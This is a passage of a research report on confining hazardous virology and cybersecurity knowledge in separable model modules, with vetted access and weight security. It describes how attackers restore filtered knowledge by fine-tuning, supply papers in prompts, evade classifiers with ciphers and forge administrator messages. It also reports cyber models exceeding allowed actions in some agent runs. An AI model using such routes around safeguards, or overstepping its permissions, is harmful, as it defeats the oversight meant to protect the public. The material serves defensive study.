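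The last row of the table shows a possible improvement. Every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical text, to make the model worse at predicting it. At the largest size, this raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, which is 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining. Loss on general text barely changed, but the model lost somewhat more biology knowledge than with filtering alone.

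Their experiments also show that a test can mislead if nobody tries to retrain the model. In one version, suppression and ordinary training shared the optimiser's running averages. Before retraining, this version appeared to have lost much more medical knowledge than the version with separate averages. Nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of retraining, and at 224 million weights the version with shared averages was easier to restore.

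A developer could use suppression on the base model and then add an adapter for vetted users. The adapter would also have to overcome the suppression, but the developer can easily train it on a few million extra tokens. Suppression would be harder to combine with GRAM, whose modules rely on some knowledge of the subject in the shared core. Glarou and Jaggi tested neither combination.

### Larger models have more to lose

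In the experiments by Roland and colleagues, removal with GRAM, adapters or filtering worked better as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. When they kept virology and removed the other subjects, the gap between the ordinary model and the public part of the other models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on general text. The two largest sizes had only one run per method, so the trend there is less certain.

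Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned that and spends more of its training on the details of each subject, so it misses more when the developer withholds a subject.

The larger models also resisted retraining better, but the test's design explains part of this. The sample stayed at about 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew with the model. That works out to about 22% of a subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker with a bigger model could collect more text.

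Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar widening gap in protein language models. These models are trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on data that included viral proteins and some on data that left them out. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more at each larger model size, while performance on other proteins hardly changed.

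Their larger models also needed more text to recover because, although they learned faster, they had a wider gap to close. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number of tokens needed after filtering fell slightly as models got larger. So larger models clearly lose more when a developer filters out a subject, but it is less clear that the subject becomes much harder to put back.

### What follows from general science

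Some virology is general biology applied to viruses, so a model that keeps its knowledge of biology can work out some virology. Maiwald and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much. They asked each protein model to rank mutations by their effect, then measured how well the ranking correlated with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model and by 0.071, or 36% as much, in the model trained on no viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the two improved equally.

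Roughly a third of the improvement on viruses came from non-viral proteins. Further training on permitted data added to this. Training the filtered 3B model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

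In the larger models, filtering also hurt predictions of how well a mutated virus functions more than predictions of whether its protein stays stable. This makes sense if stability depends on physics that all proteins share. But when the researchers removed only some groups of viruses, most of the damage was limited to those groups, so what the models learned about other viruses did not fully make up for the missing data.

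One objection in online discussions of filtering is that a capable model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from general chemistry and biology, helped by scattered hints in news articles and fiction, even if the developer had removed every document on the subject. The user would only have to describe the desired result without naming it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove so much science, or weaken the model's reasoning so much, that the model would be of little use to anyone. Language models may not be good enough at this reconstruction yet, but it requires the same reasoning skills that developers are trying to improve.

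This objection is stronger for some subjects than for others. Scientists find out by experiment which mutations let a particular virus escape a particular antibody, and general biology gives only a rough idea of the answer. But anyone who reads code well enough can find a flaw in a computer program. Withholding a cybersecurity module from a model that is excellent at programming may therefore achieve much less than withholding a virology module. The experiments so far can't settle this, because they used models with at most 7 billion weights and no training as assistants, which are too weak for the test to mean much.

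O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents. Filtering has worked less well against tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any part of its training data. A module is therefore a reasonable way to withhold knowledge of advanced virology but a poor way to prevent these tendencies.

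### Papers in the prompt

A user who has the right papers can give them to the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another language model wrote, each from the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts from the models, but they could still read, and they did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

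Circuit breaking helped against this attack because it scrambles the model's internal signals whenever the subject comes up, so the model can't use an abstract either. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted the attack, but no defence the researchers tried, including this combination, held when they fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract.

Finding one answer in one abstract is much easier than planning an experiment from fifty papers that partly disagree. The test shows that the public model can use virology it is given, but it doesn't show that the model can replace years of training. A user also has to know which papers to supply, and a novice may not. But a model with a search tool could find them itself, which would remove much of this obstacle.

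When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented GRAM on an online forum, a reader asked whether the method stays useful once models can rederive missing knowledge or keep learning after release. The reply was that GRAM is as useful as data filtering in this respect, and that filtering still helps. If a user feeds a closed model large amounts of virology, the developer can monitor the prompt and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. The user also has to pay for the model to read perhaps millions of tokens that a model trained on virology would not need.

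The first part of the reply fails for open-weight models because anyone can run them on a private machine, where no developer sees the prompt. The second part still holds, since reading papers takes computing power wherever the model runs, but the amount is modest for someone who cares about the result.

Even with a hosted model, monitoring prompts brings back a problem that the module was supposed to reduce, because a classifier has to tell legitimate users from attackers. A vaccine designer without access to the module would paste in the same papers on antibody escape as an attacker. The classifier does have more evidence than it would from a short question, because an attacker has to include the specialist material in the prompt. The module therefore makes the classifier's task easier, but the classifier is still needed.

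### The price of a substitute

Outsiders who can train the public model could train a substitute for the withheld module from published papers, so withholding it adds at most the cost of that training. For small models, the computing costs very little. Maiwald and colleagues take the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* as the amount needed to recover what filtering removed. They estimate that training on that many tokens takes about 10 hours on a single H200, a data-centre chip, and costs about $50, or in any case under $100, provided the attacker already has the text.

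They measured the cost for their own protein models:

| Protein model | Computation to recover (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|
| **150M weights** | 0.29–0.44 |
| **650M weights** | 4.1–4.6 |
| **3B weights** | 14–24 |

The last row corresponds to a cost of $47 to $79. Restoring the model's performance on viral proteins slightly worsened its performance on other proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain.

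The cost of restoring the knowledge rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, the cost grew roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, a model 100 times larger would cost up to about $8,000 to restore. Between 150 million and 650 million weights, the cost grew almost with the square of the size, and at that rate the same model would cost several hundred thousand dollars. These extrapolations are very crude, and protein models may be a poor guide to language models.

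A developer's costs offer another estimate. In the 800M experiment by Roland and colleagues, training all four adapters took about 2.5% of the total computation, so one adapter took about 0.6%. At that rate, an outsider would pay about $60,000 to train one adapter for an open-weight model that cost $10 million to pretrain. Trained on the same papers, the substitute should be about as good as the real module. An attacker who only wants virology could pay even less, since they don't have to preserve the model's other abilities.

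O'Brien and colleagues believe that good training text, rather than computing power, will become the main bottleneck. They note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make and infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to assemble a suitable collection. The comparison probably overstates the difficulty for published virology. Much of the work on WMDP went into writing and checking questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and Roland and colleagues took their virology papers from a public archive. Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant protein data is also public already. Text on the most dangerous details is more likely to be hard to find, since much of it was never published, and nobody has measured how well a model can fill those gaps from related papers. Attackers also need some skill in training models, which Maiwald and colleagues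 expect some to lack.

The value of withholding a module therefore depends on what the developer trained it on. If the module contains only what is in public archives, an outsider with an open-weight public model can build something similar. If it also contains unpublished results or thousands of worked examples by specialists, a substitute would be much worse, so the module would be worth withholding. If the public model is closed, outsiders can't train it and would have to start from an open-weight model instead. Withholding the module then gives more protection the further open-weight models lag behind the developer's own.

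## How would access for vetted users work?

When a module stays on the developer's servers, the developer has to decide for every request whether to run it. The software for this is fairly simple, but choosing the right users is harder. The best evidence on how to choose them comes from the programmes AI companies already run for cybersecurity, which use separate models and adjustable safeguards instead of modules.

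### One request through a hosted system

Suppose a virologist at the vaccine laboratory asks which parts of a viral protein a certain antibody recognises. Her software sends the question with a secret key for her account. The server checks the key and looks up the permission record that the developer created when it vetted the laboratory. The record might allow only virology, for one project, until the end of the year.

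It is then better for the server to run only the modules the question needs, rather than all those the user may access, because combining modules lowers quality, especially with adapters. Either the user or a program can choose them. If the program chooses badly, the answer gets worse, but the user gains no extra access because the program chooses only among permitted modules.

The model writes its answer with the virology module on. A classifier may still screen the answer, with looser rules for virology and the usual rules for everything else. Finally, the server logs the account, the time, the modules that ran and the permission that allowed them, so the developer can investigate if something goes wrong.

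Permission to use a module has to come from the developer's own database, never from the prompt. A user can type anything into a prompt, including a forged message from an administrator, and may fool a model that takes such claims into account, but nothing typed there can change the database.

### Many adapters on one base model

The developer doesn't need a separate copy of the model for each group of users. A server usually processes many requests together in a batch, and each request can use a different adapter. For request $i$, a layer computes

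$$y_i = W x_i + B_{a(i)}\big(A_{a(i)}\,x_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers for a token in that request, and $a(i)$ is the adapter the server has chosen for the request. The server multiplies each $x_i$ in the batch by the shared matrix $W$, which takes most of the computation. It then adds a small correction for each request, or nothing if the request comes from a member of the public. The server must not merge an adapter into $W$, because everyone in the batch uses $W$.

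*AdapterSwap* gives an idea of the memory this takes. Fleshman and Van Durme trained 21 adapters of rank 64 on each of several models with about 7 billion weights. For Llama-2-7B, an adapter of that rank on all the main matrices has about 160 million weights. (They report that their adapters are under 0.1% of the size of the base model, but that seems too low for this rank, since 160 million weights is about 2%.) At two bytes per weight, the base model takes about 14 gigabytes and the 21 adapters take about 7 in total, so they would all fit on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

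Sharing creates a risk through the cache, which holds the intermediate results a model keeps for text it has already read. If two users send the same long document, the server can save time by reusing the first user's cache for the second. But if the virology module was on for the first user, the cached results come partly from that module, and the second user would benefit from it without permission. The server therefore has to label each cache with the permission under which it was made.

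To withdraw access, the developer changes the permission record and discards the user's caches. The user's next request runs without the module, and nothing needs retraining. This is the main advantage of hosting the module over giving users a copy of it, although users keep the answers they have already received.

### What AdapterSwap guarantees

*AdapterSwap* assigns each group of documents its own adapter, and the adapter inherits the group's access rules. In a hospital, for example, a cardiologist and a finance officer might both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer could draw on patient records, while the finance officer's would draw on payroll and spending on supplies.

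To choose an adapter, the system converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with samples from each group. It ranks the adapters by how well they match, removes those the user may not access, and runs the highest-ranked one left.

Fleshman and Van Durme tested this on pages from 21 websites and treated each site as a separate access group. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half. Perplexity, their measure, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

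| Perplexity | Falcon-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct adapter always used** | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| **System chooses, user has full access** | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| **System chooses, correct adapter blocked** | 16.1 | 68.0 | 15.2 | 28.2 |

Blocking the correct adapter made the model much worse at predicting the pages. Part of this drop may have come from the other site's adapter that the model used instead. Users with full access also got somewhat worse predictions, because the system picked the correct adapter only 69% to 81% of the time. Running the best three adapters at once nearly always included the correct one but gave far worse results, with a perplexity of 1,456 on Gemma.

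The researchers trained each adapter on its pages ten times and tested it on those same pages, so the experiment measures how well the model remembers particular documents. The method guarantees only that a document used to train a single adapter can't influence the answers given to users who lack that adapter. The same facts may still be in the base model or in another group's adapter. Two of the 21 groups were the scientific publishers PLOS and Frontiers, and a user barred from one could learn much the same biology from the other. To restrict hazardous knowledge, the developer would have to group the documents by subject and start from a base model that lacks knowledge of the hazardous subject.

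The design also lets the developer remove a document later, for instance after deciding that a paper is too dangerous even for vetted users. Only the adapter trained on that document needs retraining, which took up to 80 times less computation than retraining on the whole collection.

### Keeping a module off and keeping an ability private

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built a hosted system for mixture-of-experts models and attacked it. Their attacker can write any prompt, pose as an administrator, and exploit missing permission data, batches that mix different users, and old caches. The attacker can't alter the permission database, the weights, or the software and machine that run the model, so the protection holds only if the developer keeps all of these secure.

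They added 16 private experts to each of two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. Before the router picks experts for a token, the server adds a number $m_e$ to the score of each expert $e$ in those layers:

$$m_e = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if this request may use expert } e \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in REX's training, the router can't pick an expert with a score of minus infinity, whatever the prompt contains. Requests with permission use only the private experts in those two layers, and all other requests use only the original experts. If the permission data is missing or malformed, the server treats the request as having no permission.

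The private experts learned from 16 million tokens of examples in which a model calls outside software correctly, a harmless skill that stood in for a restricted one. Huang and Singh then tested three claims separately:

1. Without permission, no private expert runs.
2. Training the private experts leaves the public weights unchanged.
3. The private experts give the model an ability that the public version lacks. For a set of tasks $D$ and a scoring rule $S$, the size of the difference is

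$$\Delta_D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[S(x, \text{with permission}) - S(x, \text{public})\big]$$

The evidence for the first two is strong. The attacks produced 96 events in which the server should have refused permission, and no private expert ran in any of them. Independent counters attached to the experts matched the server's logs. Three training runs left the public weights unchanged. When the researchers gave permission, withdrew it and gave it again, the model gave exactly the same answers as before.

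The evidence for a separate ability is mixed:

| Success rate (%) | Public model | Private experts on |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3, tasks like the training examples** | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| **Qwen3, ToolFailBench** | 50.7 | 72.0 |
| **Qwen3, CCTU** | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tasks like the training examples** | 9.0 | 36.0 |

On CCTU, a set of 160 harder tasks that the researchers kept sealed until the final test, the access control always kept users without permission from reaching the private experts, but the public model did just as well without them. Even a perfectly reliable block on a virology module would be just as ineffective if the base model had been trained on the virology literature. Leaving the public weights unchanged doesn't help either, because the model retains any knowledge it already had. The experiments on removal and retraining are therefore still needed to show that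 the public model lacks the knowledge.

Huang and Singh also trained a LoRA adapter with the same number of weights, which scored 55% on the tasks like its training examples and 70.7% on ToolFailBench. They later added a switch meant to disable the adapter for requests without permission. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times during those requests, compared with about 2.9 million times during permitted ones. They didn't identify the cause, and it may be a fault in this particular switch. A developer should still measure whether an adapter is off. Comparing answers isn't enough, because they can differ for harmless reasons, such as how the server groups requests. In one of their tests, 99 of 100 answers from the model without permission differed from saved answers of the public model, although no private expert had run.

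### Deciding which requests need permission

Wybitul proposes that experts in each field sort its sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, and that the developer set a check users must pass to access each category. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, but users need to prove their identity to see protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and need a biosafety certificate to see details of viral surface proteins.

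The categories have to be narrower than those in most existing rules, which classify whole organisms or chemicals. To grow a dangerous pathogen, someone needs to know how to obtain it, cultivate it, purify it and operate the equipment. Experts would judge how often people use each of these kinds of knowledge for harmless or harmful purposes.

For the middle category, Wybitul suggests commercial identity checks or ORCID, a registry of researchers, at an estimated one-time cost of under $2 per user. An attacker with a valid passport could still pass an identity check, but the check is meant to discourage misuse and leave a record for investigators. For the highest category, he relies on certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens, so the AI developer doesn't have to vet virologists itself.

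A developer could start by asking users to verify themselves only when its system would otherwise refuse a request. No user would be worse off, since anyone who declines gets the same refusal as today. But an attacker can still piece together dangerous information by asking ordinary-looking questions that the system already answers. Closing that gap would mean asking legitimate users to verify themselves for answers they now get without a check.

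To estimate how many requests this would affect, Wybitul searched the topic labels of 1 million anonymised conversations with Anthropic's Claude for words such as "virus", "immune" and "infect". The matching topics made up 0.85% of the conversations. He treats this as an upper limit for biology, because it assumes that every question related to pathogens needs a check. The keywords also include "neuro" and words that begin with "cell", which catch a lot of harmless biology.

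The check would burden biologists more than the average suggests. Wybitul used a similar method and found that all of biology made up 2.98% of conversations, so the crude rule would affect more than a quarter of biology conversations. The data came only from Claude's free and Pro accounts, and a research laboratory with a business account would probably meet the check much more often. This may be acceptable for a one-time check, since a biologist who has passed it isn't stopped again.

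### Using the module as an alarm

A developer also needs a way to detect when an answer falls into a restricted category. The usual tool is a classifier, which is often smaller than the main model because it has to work fast. Attackers can exploit the difference, for example by writing in a cipher that the model can read but the classifier can't.

Wybitul suggests using the module itself to detect restricted content. For example, if a question involves virology, the model activates its virology module while answering. A separate program detects the activation and stops the model unless the user has permission. An attacker who finds a prompt that doesn't activate the module avoids this check, but also loses access to the knowledge stored in the module.

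The idea works only if the knowledge is confined to the module. If the rest of the model also contains knowledge of virology, an attacker can get an answer without setting off the alarm. The idea also requires a model that activates its modules by itself, which GRAM doesn't do because the developer sets its switches.

REX's router could serve as the alarm, but it gives the added experts some weight on general text and less than half of the weight on cybersecurity texts. A low threshold would therefore interrupt ordinary conversations, while a high one would miss some restricted answers. Wybitul did not test the alarm, but he proposes that in uncertain cases the system continue with closer logging and a safety review before the user sees the answer.

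### Privacy, unequal access and subjects that overlap

Any system that links people's identities to their questions creates a record that the developer could misuse or leak. This would worry a laboratory with unpublished research. Wybitul replies that developers should publish clear privacy policies and use tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which studies usage patterns while protecting individual users' privacy. That helps with routine monitoring, but an investigator trying to find out who asked for a dangerous protocol needs a record that identifies the person. A developer can limit who sees such records and how long it keeps them, but it needs some of them to have the audit trail that the identity checks are supposed to provide.

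Biosafety certificates also differ between countries, and some countries don't issue an equivalent, so requiring one could exclude competent researchers because of where they work. Wybitul proposes cooperating with regional authorities and reviewing these researchers individually in the meantime. Individual review is slow and depends on the developer's judgment, which the certificates were meant to replace.

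Access to cybersecurity models already varies by country. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among those using its tools. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless login, OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on organisations and countries it considers high-risk. There may be good security reasons for this, but a researcher in an excluded country can't get access by proving who they are.

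The most difficult objection is that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. Wybitul argues that experts can sometimes separate the dangerous parts, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Where they can't, he would introduce the checks for some users first, measure how much they get in the way, and adjust them for each field. He expects developers to make no changes in many fields. This is a reasonable way to manage the disruption, but if knowledge can't be divided, the developer still has to inconvenience many legitimate users or leave a gap for attackers.

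### What AI companies do now

OpenAI started a programme for vetted security workers in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the same reason that Wybitul gives for biology. A request to find weaknesses in software can come from its owner or from an attacker. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

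Individuals who want OpenAI's trusted cyber access have to show a government identity document and pass a further identity check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which protects the account if someone tricks them into revealing a password. Accounts without such a passkey return to standard access. Organisations fill in a form about themselves and their intended use, and OpenAI makes their answers part of the contract.

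In August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems, with two tiers of access called Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each version carries out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system:

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
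| **Separate screening of cyber requests** | On | Removed | Reduced |
| **Advanced requests completed** | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse. Switching off a classifier does help vetted users with more routine work. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the standard model refuses to write a demonstration of a published software flaw, but the same model with trusted access writes it. For the most advanced work, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less.

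The separate models have also become more capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to outperform the general model on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber received extra training on finding and exploiting flaws. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at some of these tasks but wrote less detailed reports. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI says the model does better at most cyber tasks than GPT-6 Astra, the general model it is based on, even when Astra doesn't refuse. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest that vetted users now get additional skill as well as fewer refusals, which is closer to what a module is supposed to provide.

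By late November, OpenAI's controls were much like the checks on the virologist's request. Even after a user was approved, an administrator had to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and the user then had to turn it on for each request. GPT-6 Cyber required separate approval and accepted requests only from approved network addresses. Customers could not build Daybreak into products for others. Daybreak Blue left the standard safeguards in place on the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so users who wanted fewer refusals from those models needed the stricter Red tier.

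Anthropic initially restricted its Mythos model to around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026). Its Glasswing programme gives vetted users access to abilities that its public models might block, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI also started small with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a few testers responsible for critical systems, including the US government, had access to the model's full cyber abilities.

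### Where vetting can fail

Each additional approved user raises the risk that someone will misuse the access or lose control of their account. Suppose that each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing either, independently of the others. With 50 users, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%. With 5,000 users, it is over 99%. The rate is invented, but the example shows why a programme with thousands of users needs good monitoring as well as good initial checks.

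A small programme shuts out many people who would use the access well. Before the August expansion, many security workers found that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some researchers still say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

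Identity checks and account security mainly stop people who pose as approved users or steal their accounts. They don't stop a genuine employee who later decides to do harm. To catch such a person, a developer depends on monitoring and on the employer noticing. OpenAI's announcements from February, May and August describe its checks but don't give the share of applicants it rejects or the number of approved accounts it later closes. Without such figures, outsiders can't judge how well the vetting works.

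Vetting users doesn't reduce the risk that an honest user will accidentally cause harm with an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself. When OpenAI tested two models without the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went beyond what it was allowed to do in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%.

### What a module would change

Roland and colleagues object that existing access tiers apply to whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either everything the model can do or a weaker model. OpenAI's system is already more precise, since it can relax the rules on cybersecurity for a single request and leave its other rules in place. A developer can therefore give different users different permissions without modules.

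Modules would matter when the safeguards fail. Under standard access and Daybreak Blue, everyone uses the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone who jailbreaks it can get whatever it has learned about attacking computers. They would get much less if that knowledge were in a module that the server had not switched on.

A developer could also save money by not running a separate specialist model. In November, OpenAI's list of models for vetted users included three generations of cyber models alongside the general ones. Adapters on one base model could replace some of these and run on the same machines. An adapter would probably have to hold the permissive behaviour as well as the extra skill, because a virology module added to an assistant that refuses virology questions would be as frustrating as Daybreak Blue was on the advanced requests. The developer would have to train the full model to answer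 such questions and the public model to keep refusing any it can still answer.

These programmes also concern cybersecurity, where a module may protect least because the subject is so close to ordinary programming. Virology is better suited to a module, but its users are harder to vet. A security tester can often show that they own the system they want to test, whereas a virologist who asks about antibody escape has no equally simple way to prove their purpose. Wybitul's certificates help by showing that someone can handle pathogens safely, but they don't show what that person plans to do.

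An authorised user can also copy an answer and send it to anyone, and a module does not prevent this. Huang and Singh exclude this case from their guarantee.

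## Can a module be kept from leaking once it is handed out?

Once a laboratory has the module as a file, the developer depends on the laboratory's security and on the honesty of everyone there with access to the file. Several countermeasures make copying harder or help trace a leak, but none can undo a leak.

### A small file that works for anyone

The virology module in Roland and colleagues' 800M model has 49.2 million weights, so at two bytes per weight it takes up about 98 megabytes. A module for a larger model is bigger but still easy to copy. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, consider an adapter with 1% as many weights as its base model. For a base model with 100 billion weights, the adapter has 1 billion weights and takes up about 2 gigabytes at the same two bytes per weight.

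An office connection of 100 megabits per second would send the 98-megabyte file in 8 seconds and the larger adapter in under 3 minutes. The 200-gigabyte base model, which has 100 billion weights, would take about four and a half hours. This difference weakens a standard protection for large models, which is to physically limit how much data can leave the place where the model runs. If the limit is so tight that copying 200 gigabytes would take a year, copying an adapter 1% of that size would still take less than four days.

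A module is a file of numbers, and anyone who combines it with the right base model gets the full model. Encryption protects the file on its way to the laboratory, but an ordinary computer must decrypt it before using it. If the base model is open-weight, someone who steals the module can legally download the base model.

### Why a new base model doesn't revoke a leaked module

A developer who learns of a leak cannot disable the stolen module by releasing a new base model. Suppose the public model's weights are $W_1$ and the stolen adapter adds $BA$. The developer could publish new weights $W_2$, which the old adapter fits badly, and send vetted users a new adapter. The thief could still run $W_1 + BA$, because the new release doesn't change the thief's copies of $W_1$ and $BA$.

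The developer can delete $W_1$ from its own website, but not the copies other people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

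Some people also archive open-weight models. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning programmers, describes a members-only site that keeps models available in case the original hosts remove them. Members share the files directly with each other and earn four times the usual credit for a model with only one copy left. At the end of November 2026, the public catalogue had 33 entries, and 23 of them were models whose refusals someone had removed. The original files were all still on their usual host, so nobody had yet needed the archive to replace one. It would still make an old base model easier to find.

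Changing the base does make the stolen pair gradually fall behind what vetted users have. This helps more in cybersecurity, where software owners fix old flaws, than in virology, where a fact about how a virus enters a cell remains true.

### Restricted weights that have leaked before

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan in early March, and copies spread quickly through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy. Meta also sent copyright takedown requests.

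In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent a leak (US Senate, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers use it there. A module's developer has the same choice between shipping the module and hosting it.

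The next case involved far fewer recipients. TechBriefly (2024) reported that on 28 January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Three days later Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024) that the model was Mistral's and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file was a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* adds that Mensch didn't ask for the file to be removed and joked that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

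Neither model was dangerous in the way an advanced virology module might be. Meta wanted many researchers to have LLaMA, and Mistral's model was already out of date, so both companies had less reason to guard their files. Two cases also don't give a leak rate, because restricted models that don't leak don't make the news. But Mistral's model leaked without a break-in at the company, and LLaMA probably did too. Leaks may usually happen when someone who is allowed to have a file passes it on.

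A hosted model can leak in a different sense, when unauthorized people gain access to it. Anthropic announced a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says a small group on Discord reportedly gained access the same day. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from details that hackers had taken from another company. A security executive estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and said a leak was bound to happen. *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* (Landymore) reports that the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

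| | What outsiders got | Apparent route | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA, 2023** | The weights | An approved recipient | Ask websites to remove copies |
| **Mistral's model, 2024** | The weights | An employee of a customer | Ask websites to remove copies |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, 2026** | Use of the model | A contractor's access | Close the access |

The group reportedly still had access to Mythos when the story came out, so hosting a model does not guarantee a quick response. But the group could use the model only while Anthropic's servers processed its requests.

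As with user accounts, the risk of a leak grows with the number of laboratories, but it also accumulates over the years because a leaked file stays leaked. Suppose 20 laboratories hold the module and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of it, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that all 20 copies are still contained after five years is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

### Could a small laboratory guard the file?

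The best-known guidance on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels, from SL1 to SL5, and recommend measures for each. They also identify 38 ways to attack and estimate which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company of one of the co-authors. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* groups the attacks into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and using stolen passwords.

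Later work has concentrated on the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. The standard has 43 requirements and a target date of 2028 or 2029. It focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because organisations have to plan these years ahead. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the work involves more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, and covers dishonest employees and compromised suppliers as well as hackers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. A university virology department could not meet this standard by itself.

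The lower levels are more realistic. In a follow-up report on protecting research ideas, RAND notes that the measures at these levels are close to good industry practice, which most leading AI developers may already follow. But these companies have full-time security teams, while a laboratory of 15 people may share one computer administrator with the rest of its building. The American standards agency NIST is also writing security requirements for AI systems. Its outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI (NIST, 2026) assumes that they already meet the agency's "moderate" baseline, a general set of security controls. Many small laboratories would first have to reach that baseline.

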